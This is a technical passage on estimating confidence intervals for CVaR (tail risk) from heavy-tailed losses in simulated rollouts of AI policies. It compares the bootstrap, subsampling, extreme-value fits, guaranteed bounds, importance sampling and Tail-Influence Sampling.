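| Tail index | 20 draws | 100 draws | 500 draws |
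|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 90.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 1.5 | 91.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| 1.75 | 92.3% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| Normal data | 92.9% | 94.5% | 94.9% |

Coverage levels off below 95%, as the theory predicts, but few evaluators would worry about 93.4%. The shortfall is small because the distribution is symmetric. A huge value on either side pulls the sample mean away from the true mean but also widens the interval, so the interval often still contains the true mean. A sample without huge values gives a narrow interval, but its mean is also close to the true mean, because the missing values would have fallen equally on both sides.

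The second half of this argument does not hold for losses, which have only one heavy tail. When a sample contains no huge losses, the estimate is too low.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) tests 90% confidence intervals for the ratio of two means on simulated Pareto data. For tail indices below 2, intervals from a standard formula and from every tested version of an established bootstrap method contained the true ratio less than 20% of the time. A ratio may be harder to estimate than a single mean, so these figures do not transfer directly to CVaR.

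Methods designed for infinite variance also fail when the data are strongly skewed. Cornea and Davidson tested several modified bootstraps on 1,000 draws from a fully skewed stable distribution with an index of 1.1. The tests rejected a true hypothesis at rates that differed from the intended rate by up to 70 percentage points.

Coverage for CVaR itself can be roughly estimated in the Pareto example. If the other losses are about average, the formula's 95% interval lies entirely below the true CVaR of 22.1 whenever the largest loss is below about 82, which happens in 26% of evaluations. Chance variation in the other large losses makes misses somewhat more common, so coverage is probably near 70%. The percentile bootstrap should do only slightly better, even with 50 losses in the tail, which might look like enough in an evaluation report.

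### Bounded losses

One objection is that simulated losses are usually bounded, for example at 50 in Duffey's environment or at 10 on a judge's scale. Bounded losses have finite variance, so Athreya's theorem does not apply, and the bootstrap must work with enough rollouts.

The objection is correct, but it can require more rollouts than an evaluator can run. Suppose the simulator limits the Pareto losses to 10,000, which lowers the true CVaR only from 22.1 to 21.7. One rollout in a million reaches the limit, so 99.9% of evaluations with 1,000 rollouts produce the same data, and therefore the same poor bootstrap intervals, as they would without it. The limit helps only when an evaluation has enough rollouts to reach it regularly, which here means millions.

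Nor does the problem require a power law. Suppose a policy loses 10 in almost every rollout and 10,000 in one rollout out of 2,000. Its CVaR is

(0.0005 × 10,000 + 0.0495 × 10) / 0.05 = 109.9

With 1,000 rollouts, there is a 61% chance that the disaster never happens. Every observed loss is then 10, so the estimated CVaR and both ends of the bootstrap interval are also 10. If the disaster happens once, the estimate rises to 210 and the percentile interval runs from 10 to 609. The 95% interval contains the true value in about 39% of evaluations, and nearly all the misses make the policy look safer than it is.

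This is the zero-count problem from violation probabilities, except that the missing event now also has a loss attached. For the two-point loss, 20,000 rollouts largely solve the problem, because an evaluation of that size contains about ten disasters. For a power-law loss, no number of rollouts is enough, because there are always larger and rarer disasters than the ones the evaluator has seen.

The size of the limit on losses matters more than whether there is one. If an event has not occurred in 1,000 rollouts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.003 on its probability. If losses range from 0 to 10, such an event could add at most 0.003 × 10 / 0.05 = 0.6 to CVaR. If the limit is 10,000, it could add up to 600.

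A 0–10 score therefore keeps the interval reliable, but it can hide differences between severe losses. If deleting one customer's file and deleting the whole database both score 10, the scores no longer reflect the heavy tail of the actual losses. The interval is then accurate for the average score of the worst rollouts, which may not be the quantity the institution cares about.

Real online shopping data show the same pattern. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (Taddy, Lopes and Gardner, 2016) examines weekly spending in 174 groups of eBay users, each with between 1 million and 30 million people. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000, but they accounted for 20% of all spending. The fitted tails implied infinite variance in about two-thirds of the groups. Weekly spending has a limit, so its true variance must be finite,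 but Taddy and colleagues warn that a very large variance also causes serious problems.

### Warning signs

The simplest check is to delete the largest loss and recompute the interval. To see what to expect, consider an evenly spread sample of 1,000 Pareto losses, with one loss at the middle of each thousandth of the distribution. At an index of 1.5, its three largest losses are 159, 76 and 54. The intervals here come from the standard error formula, and a bootstrap would give similar ones:

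| | Index 1.5 | Index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 22.1 | 4.07 |
| Estimate | 19.2 | 4.02 |
| 95% interval | 11.9 to 26.5 | 3.42 to 4.62 |
| Estimate without the largest loss | 16.2 | 3.82 |
| 95% interval without the largest loss | 11.9 to 20.5 | 3.36 to 4.28 |

When the tail index is 1.5, deleting the largest loss from 1,000 rollouts makes the interval 41% narrower and moves its upper end below the true CVaR. When the index is 3, the same deletion makes the interval 23% narrower, but it still contains the true value. An evaluator who sees the interval narrow as much as it does at 1.5 should assume that an evaluation that happened to miss the largest loss would have produced the narrow interval, with no sign that it was wrong. The deletion is only a test, so the reported estimate should still include the largest loss.

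A mean-excess plot uses more of the data. For each threshold u, the evaluator averages L − u over the losses L above u and plots the result against u. The plot is flat for exponential losses and eventually turns down for bounded losses. For Pareto losses with tail index a, it rises in a straight line with slope 1/(a − 1), which is 2 when a = 1.5 and 0.5 when a = 3.

The right-hand side of the plot, which matters most, is the least reliable because each point there averages only a few losses. If the index is below 2, those averages have infinite variance, and if it is 1 or below, the quantity the plot estimates is infinite. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) proposes a plot that avoids this last problem. That plot still needs a fair number of large losses, and with an effective sample size of 20, its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

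The evaluator can also estimate the tail index directly. The usual method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the k-th largest, and inverts the result:

â = 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(Lⱼ / Lₖ) ]

where the sum runs over the k − 1 losses above Lₖ. Its standard error is about a/√k. With k = 50 and a true index of 1.5, the estimate usually lies between 1.1 and 1.9. With a true index of 2.5 it usually lies between 1.8 and 3.2. An estimate of 1.85 therefore fits both an infinite variance and a comfortably finite one.

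A larger k reduces this noise but brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the power law. According to Cornea and Davidson, the theory offers little guidance on choosing k, because it requires only that k grow without limit while k/N shrinks to zero. Even a very large data set may not be enough to determine whether the variance is finite. Taddy and colleagues estimated the index from 100,000 eBay users who had each spent more than $2,000. Their result was centered on 2, the boundary between finite and infinite variance, with a plausible range of roughly 1.7 to 2.4.

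*Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) proposes a more formal test. If the usual theory holds, the resampled errors, divided by their standard error, should follow a normal curve. The test measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the normal one, and rejects the usual theory if the gap is too large. It uses far fewer resamples than there are observations, because with too many it would detect the harmless departures from normality that every finite sample has. If the test does not reject the theory, an evaluator can use the ordinary interval, and having tested first does not bias it, at least in large samples.

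The test is less useful at the sample sizes of most evaluations. In the evenly spread sample with an index of 1.5, the gap between the bootstrap distribution and the normal curve is only about 0.04. With 1,000 rollouts and 126 resamples, which is a permitted choice, the test rejects only if the measured gap exceeds 0.12, so it would usually pass a sample whose interval is unreliable.

All these checks work best when the sample contains at least one very large loss. In 61% of evaluations of the two-point policy, every loss is 10, so the checks have nothing to detect. Whether a simulator can produce a much larger loss than any observed so far depends on how the simulator works, and the evaluator may learn more about that from its code and its list of possible failures than from the rollouts.

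## Intervals for heavy-tailed CVaR

An evaluator who suspects a heavy tail can draw resamples smaller than the original sample, fit a curve to the largest losses, or compute a bound from the largest loss the simulator allows. Some evaluators can also make the simulator produce large losses more often. These methods need more rollouts or more assumptions than the bootstrap does when the variance is finite, and some give very wide intervals.

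### Smaller resamples

The ordinary bootstrap fails for heavy tails because the largest observed loss appears in most resamples, often more than once. If the evaluator instead draws only m = 100 losses from N = 1,000, the largest loss appears in about 10% of resamples, and twice or more in about 0.5%. Most resamples therefore have a different largest loss, much as 100 fresh rollouts would. If m grows with N but m/N shrinks to zero, the resampled estimates reproduce the variation of an estimate from m rollouts, including its skewness.

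The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m losses with replacement, and subsampling draws them without replacement. The two methods are almost the same when m is much smaller than N.

The evaluator then has to convert the error of an estimate from m rollouts into the error of one from N. With a tail index of 1.5, going from 100 rollouts to 1,000 reduces the error of a mean to 46% of what it was, compared with 32% if the variance were finite. An evaluator who wrongly assumes a finite variance therefore gets an interval about a third too narrow.

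Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, avoid this problem by dividing each error by its own standard error, as the studentized bootstrap does:

1. Compute the mean and its standard error from all N losses.
2. Draw m losses without replacement, and compute their mean and standard error.
3. Subtract the full mean from the subsample mean, and divide by the subsample's standard error.
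4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the size q that this ratio exceeds, in either direction, in 5% of subsamples.
5. Report the full mean ± q standard errors.

A huge loss raises both the error and the standard error, so the distribution of their ratio converges as the sample grows, even if the variance is infinite. The limiting distribution is not normal and depends on the tail index, but we can estimate it from the subsamples without knowing the index.

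Romano and Wolf tested 95% intervals for the mean on samples of 100 Pareto losses, with 1,000 samples for each tail index:

| Tail index | Normal formula | Subsampling, scaled by an estimated tail index | Subsampling the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 83% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 52% | 72% | 82% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 27% | 61% |

Subsampling the ratio gives intervals with much better coverage than the normal formula, but coverage is still below 95%, and it is poor when the tail is so heavy that the mean is barely finite.

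The theory is little help in choosing m. An earlier proposal by Arcones and Giné led to m = 65 for N = 100. If m is close to N, every subsample is nearly the whole sample, so the interval shrinks toward the estimate. If m is too small, coverage can be wrong in either direction. Romano and Wolf compute an interval for every m in a range, here 4 to 30, and choose the m around which the endpoints change least. They call this rule heuristic and don't claim it is optimal.

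Smaller resamples also give wide intervals. Cavaliere and colleagues compare the ideal interval, which smaller resamples approximate in large samples, with intervals from their "wild" bootstrap, which keeps the size of each observation's deviation from the mean and flips its sign at random. With 500 symmetric draws and a tail index of 1.5, the wild bootstrap's intervals were typically about half as wide as the ideal one and still had 95% coverage. But the method works only for symmetric data, and losses with one heavy tail are not symmetric, so an evaluator has to accept the wider intervals.

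Egger, Ji and Wang (2026), in *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows*, estimate how distance, shared borders and other factors affect trade between 79 countries. Trade flows have a tail index below 2. For each resample, they draw 21 countries (79^0.7, rounded down) and refit the model to the trade among them. The resulting intervals are about 2.4 times as wide as the standard ones. The interval for the effect of a shared border widens from [0.14, 0.44] to [−0.07, 0.68], so the effect is no longer statistically significant.

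In simulations with tail indices from 1.2 to 1.8, Egger and colleagues found coverage of 88% to 94% for intervals from the smaller resamples and 79% to 90% for the standard intervals.

These coverage figures are for means and regression coefficients, not CVaR. Subsampling theory, which Romano and Wolf summarize, requires only that the estimate's error, suitably scaled, converge to a fixed distribution. Linton and Xiao derived such a distribution for CVaR when the tail index is between 1 and 2, so subsampling with the correct scaling is valid for CVaR in that range when samples are large. Subsampling the ratio probably works too, because the error in CVaR then behaves like the error in a mean of excess losses, but Romano and Wolf's proof covers only the mean.

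The large-sample condition is demanding here. With 1,000 rollouts, the rule m = N^0.7 gives resamples of about 126 losses, with only six in the worst 5%. A CVaR estimate from six losses has a substantial downward bias. The full-sample estimate uses 50 losses and has much less of this bias, so the errors of the resampled estimates are a poor guide to its error. With 10,000 rollouts, each resample has about 32 losses in the worst 5%, which is more reasonable.

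### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme-value methods estimate how fast the tail falls from the moderately large losses, then extrapolate to losses larger than any observed. They rely on a theorem that holds for nearly all common continuous distributions. Above a high enough threshold u, the excess losses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

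Here σ sets the scale, and for a heavy tail ξ is 1/a, the inverse of the tail index. So if the variance is infinite, ξ is at least 1/2, and if the mean is infinite, ξ is at least 1.

If a share p of the losses exceeds u, and p is larger than the tail share α, then

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × [ (p/α)^ξ − 1 ]

CVaR = (VaR + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

The earlier Pareto example has a tail index of 1.5, so ξ = 2/3. If u is the loss that 20% of rollouts exceed, then u = 2.92 and σ = 1.95. The formulas then give the true values, a VaR of 7.37 and a CVaR of 22.1.

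The evaluator estimates ξ and σ by maximum likelihood. A very large loss affects this fit mainly through its logarithm, so the estimates are approximately normal in large samples even if the losses have infinite variance. A formula based on this normal approximation can therefore give a valid interval when the ordinary standard error of CVaR would be meaningless.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) derive such an interval in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*. For the example with 1,000 rollouts, 200 of them above the threshold, their formula gives about 22.1 ± 13.8, nearly twice as wide as the ordinary interval of 11.9 to 26.5 from the evenly spread sample in the previous section.

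Most of this uncertainty comes from ξ, which has a standard error of 0.12. If σ stays the same, underestimating ξ by one standard error gives a CVaR of 16, and overestimating it by one standard error gives 35. Upward errors are larger than downward errors, so a symmetric interval fits poorly. Computing the interval for the logarithm of CVaR and converting back gives about 12 to 41, which is probably more accurate.

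### The threshold and its bias

A high threshold makes the estimate noisy and a low one biases it, which is the same trade-off as in choosing k for the Hill estimator. Troop and colleagues choose the threshold with an automated series of goodness-of-fit tests. On average, the chosen threshold fell between the 80th and 96th percentiles of the losses.

Troop and colleagues also correct two biases. The true tail differs from the fitted curve even with the best possible ξ and σ, and fitting the curve to data that do not quite follow it distorts the estimates of ξ and σ. Both biases depend on how quickly the tail approaches a pure power law as losses get larger. The researchers estimate this speed from the data, use it to estimate both biases, and subtract them. This correction lets them use a lower threshold and so fit the curve to more data.

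The method was tested on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with 5,000 to 50,000 losses per sample. The tail share was 0.002, so even the largest samples had 100 losses in the tail. The corrected estimate had a smaller total error than both the plain average of the worst losses and the uncorrected fit, except in a few cases with 5,000 losses. For most distributions, the 95% intervals had coverage close to 95%.

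The worst coverage was 73%, even with 50,000 losses. It occurred for a distribution whose tail converges to a power law very slowly, so the tests led to a high threshold, which left few losses for the fit. An evaluator can't easily tell from the data whether a policy has a tail like this, because the speed of convergence is hard to estimate.

The CVaR formula also requires a threshold below VaR, which is the 95th percentile when the tail share is 0.05. If the power law holds only above a higher threshold, the evaluator can average the observed losses between VaR and that threshold and use a fitted tail beyond it. Necir and colleagues' estimator does this, using the Hill estimator for the tail index, and its error is approximately normal even if the losses have infinite variance. In the Pareto example with a threshold at the 98th percentile, the fitted tail contributes 74% of CVaR, so the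 estimate still depends mainly on the extrapolation.

### Resampling from a fitted tail

Taddy and colleagues combine a fitted tail with the bootstrap. They keep the observed values below a threshold and replace those above it with a generalized Pareto distribution. They show that this bootstrap works for the mean, provided the threshold rises with the sample size. An evaluator could adapt it to CVaR as follows:

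1. Fit the generalized Pareto curve to the losses above the threshold.
2. Draw N new losses. Each comes from the observed losses below the threshold or from the fitted curve, in the observed proportions.
3. Refit the curve to the new large losses and compute CVaR from the new fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the percentiles.

Unlike ordinary resamples, these resamples can contain losses larger than any observed. Step 3 is essential because keeping the original ξ would leave out the largest source of uncertainty.

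The method also shows when the data are insufficient. With a true ξ of 2/3 and only 50 losses above the threshold, about 8% of the refitted curves would have ξ above 1, which implies an infinite CVaR. The upper end of the 95% interval would then be infinite. This interval is inconvenient but more accurate than the narrow one from an ordinary bootstrap.

Outside information about ξ can narrow the interval. Taddy and colleagues estimated ξ for 149 other groups of eBay users and used the results as a prior distribution, which significantly improved their estimates. A developer could build a prior in the same way from rollouts of earlier versions of a policy. This assumes that the new version's severe failures follow a similar pattern, which may be what the evaluation is supposed to check.

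No fitted curve can predict a kind of failure that is absent from the data. For the earlier policy that loses either 10 or 10,000, an evaluation in which every loss is 10 has no tail to fit. A heavy-tailed curve can also extrapolate to losses that cannot occur, such as losses above 50 when the simulator limits them to 50.

### Robust estimates from blocks

In *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2026) reduce the influence of extreme losses without fitting a curve. They compute the ordinary CVaR estimate from all the data, then split the data into blocks and compute an estimate from each. If the overall estimate lies outside a middle range of the block estimates, such as the 50th to 60th percentiles, they move it to the nearest end of that range.

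A simulation compared the ordinary and block-based estimates on a million samples, each of 3,250 Pareto losses with a tail index of 2.2. At a tail share of 0.1, the true CVaR is 5.2. In 1.4% of samples, the ordinary estimate was off by more than 1, compared with 0.16% for the block-based estimate. The largest ordinary estimate was 99, and the largest block-based estimate was 7.8.

Bartl and Eckstein also prove that large errors become exponentially rare as the sample grows, at the best rate any estimator can achieve. The proof does not yet give a practical interval. With a tail share of 0.05 and their published constants, it takes about 1.5 million rollouts to guarantee at most a 5% chance of exceeding the stated error. They expect that much better constants are possible. The error limit also depends on the variance of the excess losses and on how sparse the losses are around VaR, both of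 which are unknown to the evaluator.

The guarantee requires a finite variance in the tail, so it does not cover a tail index below 2, where the method would also tend to understate risk. With an index of 1.5, about two out of three large blocks give an estimate below the true CVaR. This puts the true value near the 67th percentile of the block estimates, but Bartl and Eckstein allow ranges only between the 35th and 65th percentiles.

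Like the robust fitting that Kaiser and Brazauskas recommend, the method protects against a few corrupted results but also gives less weight to real disasters. It is better suited to stable comparisons between policies with finite variance than to deciding whether a policy is safe enough.

### Why a guarantee needs a known limit

None of the methods so far guarantees its coverage at a given sample size for every loss distribution. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful interval for a mean can do so if the only assumption is that the mean is finite.

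A similar argument applies to CVaR. Suppose a procedure computes an upper bound from 1,000 rollouts and is right at least 95% of the time for every loss distribution. Now suppose we add to any well-behaved policy a disaster with loss K that happens once in a million rollouts. In 99.9% of evaluations the disaster does not occur, and the data look exactly like the original policy's. But the disaster adds about K/50,000 to CVaR, and K can be as large as we like. To be right 95% of the time for every K, the procedure must report an infinite bound in at least 94.9% of evaluations of the original policy.

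The evaluator needs a numerical bound, such as a maximum loss or an upper limit on the variance. Assuming only that the variance is finite does not help, because the altered policy has a finite variance for every K.

This result does not rule out subsampling or extreme-value fits, because their coverage guarantees are weaker. For each loss distribution that meets their conditions, coverage approaches 95% as the number of rollouts grows, but no single number of rollouts brings coverage close to 95% for all such distributions.

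### Bounds from a known maximum

If no loss can exceed a known maximum M, an upper bound for CVaR can hold at every sample size. The simplest one uses the fact that, in at least 95% of evaluations, the observed share of losses at or below any level is at most

e = √( ln 20 / 2N )

higher than the true share, at all levels at once. In the worst case, the evaluation missed a share e of outcomes that all have the maximum loss. The bound therefore assigns a share e to M and fills the rest of the tail with the worst observed losses:

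upper bound = [ e × M + (α − e) × (average of the worst share α − e of observed losses) ] / α

This formula applies if e is smaller than α, which requires at least 600 rollouts for a tail share of 0.05. With fewer rollouts, the bound is M.

Thomas and Learned-Miller published bounds of this type for CVaR in 2019, and Troop and colleagues note that these bounds apply only to bounded losses. Vincent and colleagues' bounds for robot rollouts also hold at any sample size. Bahadur and Savage's argument implies that the CVaR bound among them needs a known maximum too.

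For Duffey's policy A, M is 50 and the true CVaR is 47.41. Typical samples give these one-sided 95% upper bounds:

| Rollouts | Standard error formula or bootstrap | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| 200,000 | 47.5 | 47.8 |

With 1,000 rollouts, the guaranteed bound is useless because we already know that A cannot lose more than 50. With 10,000 or more, it is four to five times as far above the true value as the bootstrap bound. An evaluator whose simulator needs little compute may accept this larger gap in return for a guarantee.

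For heavy-tailed losses with a maximum far above the CVaR, the bound is too loose to be useful. If the Pareto losses from the earlier example have a limit of 10,000, the true CVaR is 21.7, but the bound is about 7,750 with 1,000 rollouts and still about 266 with a million.

The evaluator can do better by choosing a second level c, such as 500, before seeing the data. CVaR is at most

CVaR of the losses cut off at c + (M − c) × P(L > c) / α

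The bound above, with M replaced by c, applies to the first term. If no loss exceeds c, a Clopper–Pearson limit for zero violations bounds the probability in the second term. If each part has a 2.5% chance of error, the total is about 1,140 for a typical sample of 1,000 rollouts. This is far below 7,750 but still more than 50 times the true CVaR. The remaining gap reflects limited data, because 1,000 rollouts cannot rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand.

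Lowering M, for example with a hard spending limit on an AI agent, is a better way to tighten the bound. The limit has to apply in deployment as well as in the simulator.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator changes the scenario generator so that dangerous circumstances occur more often, then corrects for the change with weights. Each rollout's weight w is the probability of its circumstances under the original generator, divided by their probability under the altered one. The CVaR estimate is the smallest value, over all numbers c, of

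c + Σ w × (L − c)₊ / (αN)

In Duffey's environment, an evaluator could raise the switching rate from 2% per step to 50%. A rollout of A that switches before its first step would then have a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Half of all rollouts would switch this early, instead of one in 50. The evaluator would need only about one eightieth as many rollouts to estimate A's CVaR with the same precision.

The same rollouts would give a very poor estimate of A's mean loss. A rollout with no switch has a true probability of 67%, but the altered generator produces one only about once in a million rollouts, with a weight of 700,000. An evaluation of 1,000 rollouts would almost certainly contain none, so it would miss two-thirds of the probability. The standard error would not reflect this omission, because it is computed only from the rollouts that occurred.

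Importance sampling can turn an infinite variance into a finite one. Suppose the losses are Pareto with a tail index of 1.5, and the evaluator could sample them with a tail index of 0.5 instead. The weight of a loss x would be 3/x, so its weighted excess over VaR would be 3 × (1 − VaR/x), which never exceeds 3. With 1,000 rollouts, the interval for the CVaR of 22.1 would be about ± 1.4, and the bootstrap would work again if it resampled each loss together with its weight. Lowering the index only to 1.2 would leave the variance of the weighted losses infinite.

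This example assumes that the evaluator can set the size of the losses directly. A real scenario generator controls only the circumstances, so the evaluator has to know which ones lead to large losses. If the altered generator makes an unsuspected danger rarer, the few rollouts that contain it get very large weights. The weights can then be heavy-tailed too, and the estimate has the same problem that importance sampling was supposed to solve.

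A defensive mixture limits this risk. If the evaluator draws 20% of the rollouts from the original generator and computes the weights for the mixture as a whole, no weight can exceed 5. The evaluation then samples unsuspected dangers at no less than a fifth of their normal frequency.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, let the data determine where to sample more. Their method, TIS, needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it samples single steps instead of complete rollouts. It works in four stages:

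1. Sample every combination of state and action equally often in a small pilot study, and fit a model of what happens next in each.
2. Use this model to calculate how much the random outcome of each combination affects the final CVaR estimate.
3. Spend most of the remaining budget in proportion to these effects, and divide a small part equally.
4. Fit the model again to the new samples only, and calculate CVaR from it.

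Suppose there are two combinations and one has three times the effect of the other. Splitting the budget equally gives a variance proportional to 1²/0.5 + 3²/0.5 = 20. Giving three quarters of the budget to the combination with the larger effect reduces this to 1²/0.25 + 3²/0.75 = 16, which is 20% lower. The gain is much larger if there are many combinations and only a few affect the worst outcomes.

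Bourigault and colleagues tested TIS with a tail share of 0.1 on CliffWalking, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a slippery grid next to a cliff. With the same number of simulated steps, TIS had a mean squared error 76% lower than complete rollouts and 41% lower than a similar method that samples each combination according to how often the policy reaches it. Much of the advantage over complete rollouts comes from the fitted model, which uses each observation of a state at every point in the rollout where that state can occur.

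TIS can also do worse than sampling all combinations equally. When all combinations mattered equally, its squared error was four to five times as high, because the pilot study used up part of the budget and gave misleading differences between them. In tests where a language model repeatedly reviewed its own answer, a small pilot sometimes missed a rare but important outcome, and TIS then undersampled the combination that produced it. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend an "anchored" version that averages the TIS allocation with one based on how often the policy reaches each combination. For six-step reviews of financial calculations by one of the models, the anchored version's squared error was 29% to 64% of that from complete rollouts.

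They also prove that a tail-specific method has no advantage when failures are rarer than the tail share. If fewer than 5% of rollouts lose more than the minimum possible loss, then

CVaR = (mean loss − 0.95 × minimum loss) / 0.05

so whatever improves the estimate of the mean improves the estimate of CVaR equally. The policy that loses 10 or 10,000 is an example. Its mean loss is 14.995, and the formula gives (14.995 − 9.5)/0.05 = 109.9, as before.

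TIS has not solved the heavy-tail problem. Every outcome in these tests had a known range, so the variance was always finite. The main results also concern the error of the estimates, not interval coverage. The method needs a manageable number of states, so it suits a small grid or a short review process better than an agent with a long memory, whose state almost never repeats.

### Choosing a method

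| Method | What it assumes | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling or m-out-of-n bootstrap | Tail index above 1, many rollouts | Losses may have infinite variance and no curve fits well | Wide intervals, and coverage below 95% in small samples |
| Generalized Pareto fit | The tail is close to a power law above the threshold | Several hundred losses above the threshold | Wrong if the tail changes beyond the data |
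| Bootstrap from a fitted tail | The same | The evaluator wants a skewed interval or has data from similar policies | The same, and the upper end may be infinite |
| Block-based estimate | Finite variance in the tail | Stable comparisons between policies | No practical interval, and it can discount real disasters |
| Guaranteed bound | A known maximum loss | The maximum is close to the losses that matter, and rollouts are cheap | Very wide if the maximum is far away |
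| Importance sampling | The evaluator knows which circumstances are dangerous and can calculate the weights | Severe losses have known causes | A few huge weights can dominate the estimate |
| Tail-Influence Sampling | Bounded losses, few states, and a simulator that can start from any of them | A small part of the system causes most of the tail risk | A small pilot can miss what matters |
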